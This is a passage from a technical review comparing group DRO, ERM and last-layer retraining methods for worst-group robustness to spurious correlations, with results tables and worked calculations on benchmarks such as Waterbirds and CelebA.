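| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.8 |

The all-layer refit gained 2.6 points on CelebA and 2.4 on HAM10000 but lost 1.9 on Waterbirds. Given the variation over five seeds, the HAM10000 gain could easily be due to chance. The CelebA gain looks more reliable, but the ordinary refit may have been a weak baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% on CelebA with the last layer alone, and Izmailov and colleagues reached 89.4%. Hameed and colleagues also tuned their own method further than the baselines.

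Most of the features Hameed and colleagues selected came from late layers. When they selected features on unbalanced data instead, more came from early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there. Earlier layers may therefore add a little core information, but the results do not suggest that ERM discards much of it before the last layer. They did not apply the method to group DRO networks, so it is unknown whether those networks keep more of this information.

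### Core features that ERM learns poorly

The studies of entanglement mostly find that the core feature is somewhere in the ERM network, but Ye and colleagues describe a case in which ERM itself favors the wrong feature. In their two-layer linear model, the favorable bound on ERM's error after a refit applies only when the core noise (what the core feature leaves unexplained in the label) is smaller than the spurious noise.

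A network with a single coordinate shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let u be the part of the label that the core feature predicts and s the spurious feature. After long training, the coordinate is proportional to

z = αu + (1 − α)s, where α = σ_spu² / (σ_core² + σ_spu²)

In the test data, s no longer depends on the label and is pure noise with standard deviation σ_spu. To recover u at full strength, the refit has to multiply z by 1/α. This also multiplies the noise from s, leaving it with a factor of (1 − α)/α, which equals σ_core²/σ_spu². The expected squared error is then

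σ_core² + σ_core⁴ / σ_spu² = σ_core² (1 + σ_core² / σ_spu²)

The smallest possible error is σ_core², so the refit has twice the minimum error when the two kinds of noise are equal and five times the minimum when the core noise is double the other. A refit can do somewhat better by scaling down its estimate of u, but the gain is small if u varies much more than the noise. This is another case of entanglement, in which ERM fixes the proportions of the mixture.

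For wider representations, Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound. If the core noise exceeds the spurious noise, then after unlimited training the error is at least

1 + κ σ_core² / (2σ_spu²)

times the minimum. The number κ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the learned weights and on how the core feature varies. With double the core noise, the bound is 1 + 2κ, or at most three times the minimum. Unlike the single-coordinate calculation, it is a guarantee that a refit cannot do better in this model.

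Their experiment on Dominoes shows the same pattern in a real network. They started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, varied the noise in both features, and refitted the last layer before and after ERM training. ERM training raised the accuracy of the refitted layer when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, and lowered it when the core feature was noisier. In the second case, the pretrained features were better than the ones the network had after training on the task.

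This result is the clearest evidence in this section against ERM's features. It also helps explain why those features look so good on the standard benchmarks. Ye and colleagues put Waterbirds at 0% core noise and 5% spurious noise, because its labels are correct and 5% of its backgrounds don't match the bird type. A dataset with unreliable labels and a very consistent spurious feature would be much harder for ERM.

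The theory does not predict that group DRO would do better in that case, because the model has no minority group for it to emphasize. If there were a few minority examples, giving them extra weight would make the spurious feature less useful during training, and the learned mixture might then contain more of the core feature. That would improve the representation itself, but neither the theorems nor the Dominoes experiment covers this case.

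Ye and colleagues propose a remedy that relies less on labels, called Freeze then Train. It first extracts prominent features without labels, for instance by principal component analysis, and freezes them. It then learns the remaining features by ordinary supervised training and refits the last layer. Freezing preserves core features that supervised training might have neglected in favor of a less noisy spurious feature.

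On three datasets with spurious correlations, Freeze then Train beat the competing methods by averages of 1.4%, 0.3% and 4.1%, and by up to 9% in one setting. The competing methods included CVaR-DRO, which is related to group DRO but needs no group labels and concentrates on the examples with the highest loss. Since those examples can include mislabeled ones, CVaR-DRO's results don't reliably show how group DRO would do. The supervised stage of Freeze then Train can use a robust objective instead of ERM, so group DRO could be combined with the frozen features.

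### Adding an embedding penalty to group DRO

If group DRO already produced the best available representation, an extra penalty on the representation should not help. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) added such a penalty to the worst-group loss in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. They call the method SCER and use "embedding" to mean the representation.

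At each step, SCER computes the average representation of every group. The difference between groups that share a label but not a background gives a spurious direction, Δ_spu. The difference between groups that share a background but not a label gives a core direction, Δ_core. For last-layer weights β, the method lowers the first of these terms and raises the second, averaging both over the classes:

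S = β · Δ_spu / ‖β‖ and C = β · Δ_core / ‖β‖

Here ‖β‖ is the length of β, adjusted for how much the representation varies in each direction. In a simplified model, Park and colleagues prove that the worst-group error is usually Φ(S/2 − C/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With C = 2, the error is 31% when S = 1. When S = 0, it is 16%, which matches the 84% accuracy in the two-feature example.

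The SCER experiments on colored digits include the same method without the penalty, which is ordinary group DRO. With a 95% correlation between color and label, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%. With a 99% correlation, it raised accuracy from 38.7% to 56.0%, and when one minority group was missing from the training data, from 44.1% to 59.6%. Group DRO therefore seems to leave the most room for improvement when minority examples are extremely rare or absent.

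The gains on photographs are less certain. SCER reached 91.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 78.6% for group DRO, a figure Park and colleagues take from the comparison by Yang and colleagues. But Izmailov and colleagues had already reached 90.7% using group DRO with early stopping. On CelebA, SCER's 91.4% is only 0.8 points above their result.

SCER is meant to change the representation, but its gains may come partly from the last layer. Training can lower S by moving the group averages closer together, which changes the representation. Unless the implementation holds β fixed when computing the penalty's gradient, training can also lower S by turning β away from the spurious direction, which changes only the last layer. Higher base WGA could result from either change or both.

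Park and colleagues also examined group DRO's representation directly, which is rare. They plotted Waterbirds representations with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions, keeping neighbors together where possible. The ERM network's images clustered mainly by background. In the group DRO network, images with the same label still separated by background, but less clearly. In the SCER network, images with the same label mixed together regardless of background.

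If the t-SNE plots are accurate, group DRO does make the background less prominent in the representation. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that group DRO improves the features, but it is only suggestive, because t-SNE can distort distances and the researchers compared the plots by eye. It is also compatible with a tie in refit WGA, which cannot detect such a change. Fitting one balanced classifier for the bird and another for the background on each of the three representations would measure the change directly.

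## What a robust loss costs and what it adds to a balanced refit

A refitted ERM network and a well-tuned group DRO network reach nearly the same worst-group accuracy on the standard benchmarks, so the choice between them depends largely on the data, labels and computing time each needs. A balanced refit needs held-out data with enough minority examples. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues measured how much the balance of those data matters in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (December 2025).

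### Group balance in the held-out data

Earlier experiments had shown that retraining the last layer could raise worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data seemed as skewed as the training data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, in which the representations of each class's training examples converge to their average. But the representations had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The refit's smallest margin on a group's held-out examples was also a poor predictor of the group's test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

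Their second explanation was that the held-out data were better balanced after all. To test it, they controlled the group ratio, the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples. A ratio of 0.05 means one minority example for every 20 majority examples.

1. Remove examples from the training set until it has a group ratio of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, keeping its total size the same for every ratio and its classes balanced.
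2. Train a network on it by ERM.
3. Set the ratio of the held-out data separately, in the same way, and retrain the last layer on them.
4. Compare the result with an ERM network trained on both sets together, so that neither method has more data.

Retraining the last layer improved significantly on ERM only when the held-out ratio was higher than the training ratio, and a lower ratio made results worse. A network refitted at a given ratio also had about the same worst-group accuracy as one trained entirely by ERM at that ratio, so balancing a small held-out set can achieve much of what balancing the whole training set would. Repeating the experiment on Waterbirds and CelebA with a Swin Transformer, an image network whose architecture differs from ResNet-50's, gave matching results.

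Hill and colleagues also report correlations between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and the refit. The average correlation is 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA, where one of the five coefficients is 0.35. Each coefficient is for one held-out ratio, so it is apparently calculated across the five training ratios. If so, a high value would mean that the refit does better when the training set is better balanced, which could reflect a better representation. But a correlation does not measure the size of an effect. A higher training ratio also adds new minority examples, which group DRO cannot do.

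On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1.0. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing an earlier finding that the best balance for this dataset gives the majority groups more than an equal share. Equal group sizes are a good default but do not always produce the highest worst-group accuracy.

### Balancing classes instead of groups

The balance between groups can improve without group labels. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar retrained the last layer on validation data without balancing, with balanced classes and with balanced groups. On average, balancing the classes achieved 94% of the worst-group accuracy that balancing the groups did, and retraining without balancing achieved 76% of it.

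The datasets' results are clearly divided, which the average does not show. The table compares each dataset's results with the share of its held-out data, calculated from the group sizes, that belongs to one poorly classified group.

| Dataset and group | Share before class balancing | Share after class balancing | WGA, no balancing | WGA, balanced classes | WGA, balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
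| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 11.1% | 25.0% | 88.0 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| CivilComments, toxic with a demographic mention | 6.5% | 29.1% | 57.6 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.9% | 3.0% | 41.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| MultiNLI, second sentence follows but has a negation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 64.6 | 64.7 | 70.8 |

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, balancing the classes gives the group at least an equal share of the data, and group labels add almost nothing. On CelebA, balancing the classes triples the share of blond men but leaves it far below 25%, and group labels add 13 points. The MultiNLI classes are already balanced, so balancing them changes nothing.

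#### The apparent free lunch

LaBonte and colleagues also tried this without a separate validation set. They trained a network on 95% of the training data and retrained its last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes in both steps. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced ERM on all the data. They called the gain a "free lunch" because it required no extra data or group labels, but they did not explain it.

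Hill and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by drawing examples from the smaller class more often. Doing this while training a whole network can sharply reduce worst-group accuracy late in training on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining only the last layer avoids the problem because the representation stays fixed. Without class balancing in either step, Hill and colleagues found that the refit was no better than ERM on any of the four datasets, allowing for variation between runs.

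This explanation does not cover Waterbirds, where the refit on held-out training data reached 77.4%, compared with 72.6% for class-balanced ERM. But the ERM figure has a standard deviation of 3.2 points over three runs, and the refit figure is the best of four ways of splitting the data, so the gain may not be real.

The examples have to be new to the network, however they are balanced. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on class-balanced training data the network had already seen, worst-group accuracy changed by less than 2 points on every dataset.

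### Using the network's errors to balance groups

A network's errors on held-out data also reveal something about group membership, because they are more common in minority groups. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, used this to set the weights for a refit. Their method, AFR, trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data. It then retrains the last layer on the remaining 20%, giving each example a weight proportional to

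β exp(−γp)

Here p is the probability that the ERM network assigns to the correct label, and β is one divided by the number of held-out examples in the class. The number γ sets how strongly the weights favor examples that the network gets wrong. With γ = 0, the weights only balance the classes. With γ = 4.4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 50 times the weight of one from the same class with p = 0.99. A penalty on the distance from the original last layer limits how much performance on the majority the refit can sacrifice.

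On Waterbirds, γ = 4.4 gives the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the training images range from 1.2% to 73%. On CelebA, no value of γ comes close to balancing the groups. The second-worst group is 14 times as large as the worst one, so any weighting based on errors gives the larger group much more total weight.

A better formula would not solve this. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the most balanced weights it could from the ERM predictions and the labels, but those weights also failed to balance CelebA. When they balanced the weights using group labels instead, the refit reached about 86% worst-group accuracy, compared with 82.0% for AFR, so group labels added roughly 4 points in that experiment.

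LaBonte and colleagues select examples instead of weighting them. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), picks up to 500 held-out examples on which the ERM network disagrees most with a copy saved early in training, then adjusts the last layer on them. It needs class labels only for those examples. The table compares both methods with two that train on group labels. The figures for the balanced refit and group DRO come from Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison.

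| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | Tuning only | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| SELF | Tuning only | 93.0 | 83.9 | 70.7 |
| Balanced refit | Tuning and last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |
| Group DRO | Tuning and whole network | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

AFR comes within a point of group DRO on Waterbirds, but both methods that train without group labels trail group DRO by at least 4 points on the other two datasets. SELF's Waterbirds result benefits from a validation set in which each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Choosing examples at random instead of by disagreement reached 91.1% on Waterbirds and 80.2% on CelebA (with a standard deviation of 6.4 points), so it is unclear how much the disagreements contribute.

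### The cost of group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. The balanced refit needs labels only for held-out examples, and each fit uses a small fraction of them. The last column of the table gives the size of the smallest validation group multiplied by the number of groups.

| Dataset | Training examples | Validation examples | One balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|
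| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 1,199 | 532 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 19,867 | 728 |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 45,180 | 8,444 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 82,462 | 3,678 |

Group DRO usually needs the validation labels too, because researchers use them to choose its settings and checkpoint. It then needs 5,994 labels in total on Waterbirds and 182,637 on CelebA, about 5 and 9 times as many as the refit. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that almost every method for spurious correlations uses group-labeled validation data for tuning. They argue that anyone who has such data should also fit the model on it.

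A refit may not need gender labels for the whole validation set either. Hair color is the class label in CelebA, so it is already known. An annotator could record gender for all 3,056 blond people, which would find the 182 blond men, and then for about 370 people who aren't blond, which should yield about 182 men and 182 women. This would take roughly 3,400 gender labels instead of 19,867, though averaging over several different subsets would take more.

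The saving depends on how people obtain the labels. Someone has to look at each photograph to record its background, but a simple word search can find the negations in MultiNLI, so labeling all 206,175 training pairs takes almost no effort. This removes group DRO's main disadvantage.

### The cost in computing time and average accuracy

A single group DRO run takes about as long as an ERM run. Most of the compute goes to finding good settings, because each candidate requires training the whole network again. With the 18-setting grids that Izmailov and colleagues used on Waterbirds and CelebA, group DRO takes about as much compute as 18 ERM runs.

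The search is necessary because group DRO can fail at some settings. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on CelebA with a weight decay of 1, group DRO failed completely, while applying group DRO only to the last layer gave consistent results across the settings they tried.

A balanced refit needs one ERM run and one pass of the held-out data through the network. After that, each candidate setting requires only a logistic regression on the stored vectors, which take up about 160 megabytes at ordinary precision for the CelebA validation set. Qiu and colleagues found that AFR, which has a similar structure, took an average of 6% longer than ERM. *Just Train Twice*, which trains a second network with more weight on the first one's errors, took 205% longer.

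These savings matter more for large models, and a refit can also use a network someone else has trained. After storing the representations, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on 1.2 million images in minutes on one graphics processor. LaBonte and colleagues suggest retraining the last layer of large language models for the same reason, but their text experiments use BERT, a much smaller model.

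The ImageNet experiment also shows a limit of retraining only the last layer. It used images with altered textures to make the network rely more on shape. When an image's shape and texture suggested different objects, the original network's predictions matched the shape 21.4% of the time. A new last layer raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81.4%, a larger gain that came from the new training data rather than a robust loss.

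Group DRO and the balanced refit both lower average accuracy, because they give up some of the benefit of the spurious feature. In a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues on four datasets, average accuracy fell relative to ERM by a mean of 2.9 points with group DRO and 3.4 with the balanced refit. Group DRO did better on CelebA and CivilComments, and the refit did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, so average accuracy gives little reason to prefer either.

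### A robust loss on the last layer

Group DRO can train the last layer alone. Nguyen and colleagues used it this way and compared it with two simpler ways of using the same group labels. All three methods started from the same ERM representation and used the same 30% of the training data, which was held out from the network's training. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
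|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.2 | 90.4 | 78.0 | 69.1 |
| Group reweighting | 87.1 | 85.0 | 67.0 | 56.4 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 81.1 | 86.1 | 64.0 | 59.3 |

Group DRO scores 3 to 13 points higher than group reweighting. The representation is the same in every row, so this advantage comes entirely from the last layer. For a convex loss, some fixed weighting leads to the same solution as group DRO, but that weighting need not give every group the same weight. When some groups are harder than others, group DRO can find a better weighting than the equal one.

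#### Why equal weights may not be best

Suppose a representation has one coordinate and there are two groups, one for each label. The coordinate is normally distributed in each group, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in the first, and mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5 in the second. The last layer only has to choose a threshold between the groups.

With equal group weights, the threshold that gives the highest average accuracy is −0.17. It correctly classifies 87.9% of the first group and 95.2% of the second. Moving the threshold to −0.33 makes both accuracies 90.9%. Average accuracy falls from 91.5% to 90.9%, but worst-group accuracy rises by 3 points. Equal weights do not produce this threshold because they count errors in both groups equally, however many errors each group already has.

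Group DRO weights groups by their losses rather than their errors, so it would not produce exactly this threshold. But it would shift the threshold in the same direction, because the noisier group has the higher loss and gains weight until the losses are equal.

#### Comparison with a carefully fitted balanced refit

The simpler methods in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues are probably weaker than they could be. On CivilComments, both did worse than ERM without retraining, which reached 63.2%. The balanced refit by Kirichenko and colleagues, which uses an ℓ1 penalty and averages ten fits, does much better. The next table compares this refit with last-layer group DRO when both methods take their held-out examples from the validation set.

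| Dataset | Group DRO on the last layer | Balanced refit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.9 ± 0.1 | 92.9 ± 0.2 | −2.0 |
| CelebA | 88.5 ± 0.9 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | +0.2 |
| MultiNLI | 77.4 ± 1.2 | 74.7 ± 0.7 | +2.7 |
| CivilComments | 70.3 ± 0.3 | 70.1 ± 0.8 | +0.2 |

The average difference is only 0.3 points. Small differences mean little here because the two teams trained their networks separately, and Nguyen and colleagues fitted the last layer on half of the validation set, while Kirichenko and colleagues used all of it for the final fit. Group DRO's clearest lead is on MultiNLI, where Hill and colleagues found that equal group sizes lowered worst-group accuracy. A loss that adjusts group weights during training should help most on such a dataset, but last-layer group DRO could also use more examples, which might explain the lead.

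#### Skewed held-out data

A robust loss is also useful when the only group-labeled data have the same skew as the training set. A balanced refit would have to discard most of the majority examples, whereas group DRO can use all of them and adjust their weights.

Last-layer group DRO reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA with 5% of the training set, or about 8,100 images, held out. This matches the 88.3% that Nguyen and colleagues cite for whole-network group DRO, which used all 162,770 group labels. Both methods also used the labeled validation set to choose a model.

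Held-out examples are still essential with a robust loss. When Nguyen and colleagues applied group DRO to the last layer using examples already used to train the network, worst-group accuracy was only 75.2% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on CelebA.

### Too few minority examples for a refit

Holding out data to train the last layer hurts performance when the minority group is tiny. Ten percent of the Waterbirds training set contains only about six waterbirds on land. With that much held out, last-layer group DRO reached 83.5% (standard deviation 3.2 points), versus 86.0% for group DRO on the whole network. On CivilComments, holding out 5% gave 63.3% (standard deviation 7.8 points), versus 70.5% for the whole network. Training the whole network with group DRO doesn't require splitting the data, so every minority example can contribute to every layer.

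LaBonte and colleagues measured the effect of scarcity more directly. They started with a group-balanced held-out set and replaced some of the worst-group examples with majority examples from the same class, which kept the total number of examples and the class balance the same. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Share of worst-group examples kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
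|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 53.5 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 25% | 73.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 83.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 67.9 |

On CelebA, a refit with only 23 blond men among its 368 images (25% of the worst-group examples) raised worst-group accuracy from 44.1% under ERM to 78.2%. Part of the gain came from balancing the classes. A refit can lower worst-group accuracy when its data contain almost no minority examples. On Waterbirds, a refit with 2.5% of the worst-group examples scored about 19 points below ERM's 72.4%.

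Qiu and colleagues found a similar failure with 0.5% of the Waterbirds validation set, about five images. The balanced refit overfitted to these images and did worse than ERM. AFR used the same images only to choose its settings and achieved nearly its full improvement. It trained its last layer on the 20% of the training data it had set aside, which didn't need group labels. On CelebA, the balanced refit overtook AFR once enough group labels were available.

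Last-layer group DRO can work with few labels. Using 5% of the validation set, Nguyen and colleagues reached 87.8% on Waterbirds (about 60 images) and 87.3% on CelebA (about 990 images) after extra tuning. Scarce labels alone are therefore a weak reason to train the whole network with a robust loss.

The case for group DRO is stronger when minority examples are scarce, because unlabeled held-out data would then contain few of them too. In the 2026 study, group DRO outperformed a refit with only eight training images per minority group. But that refit reused examples the network had already fitted, so the result doesn't show whether group DRO would also outperform a refit on new examples.
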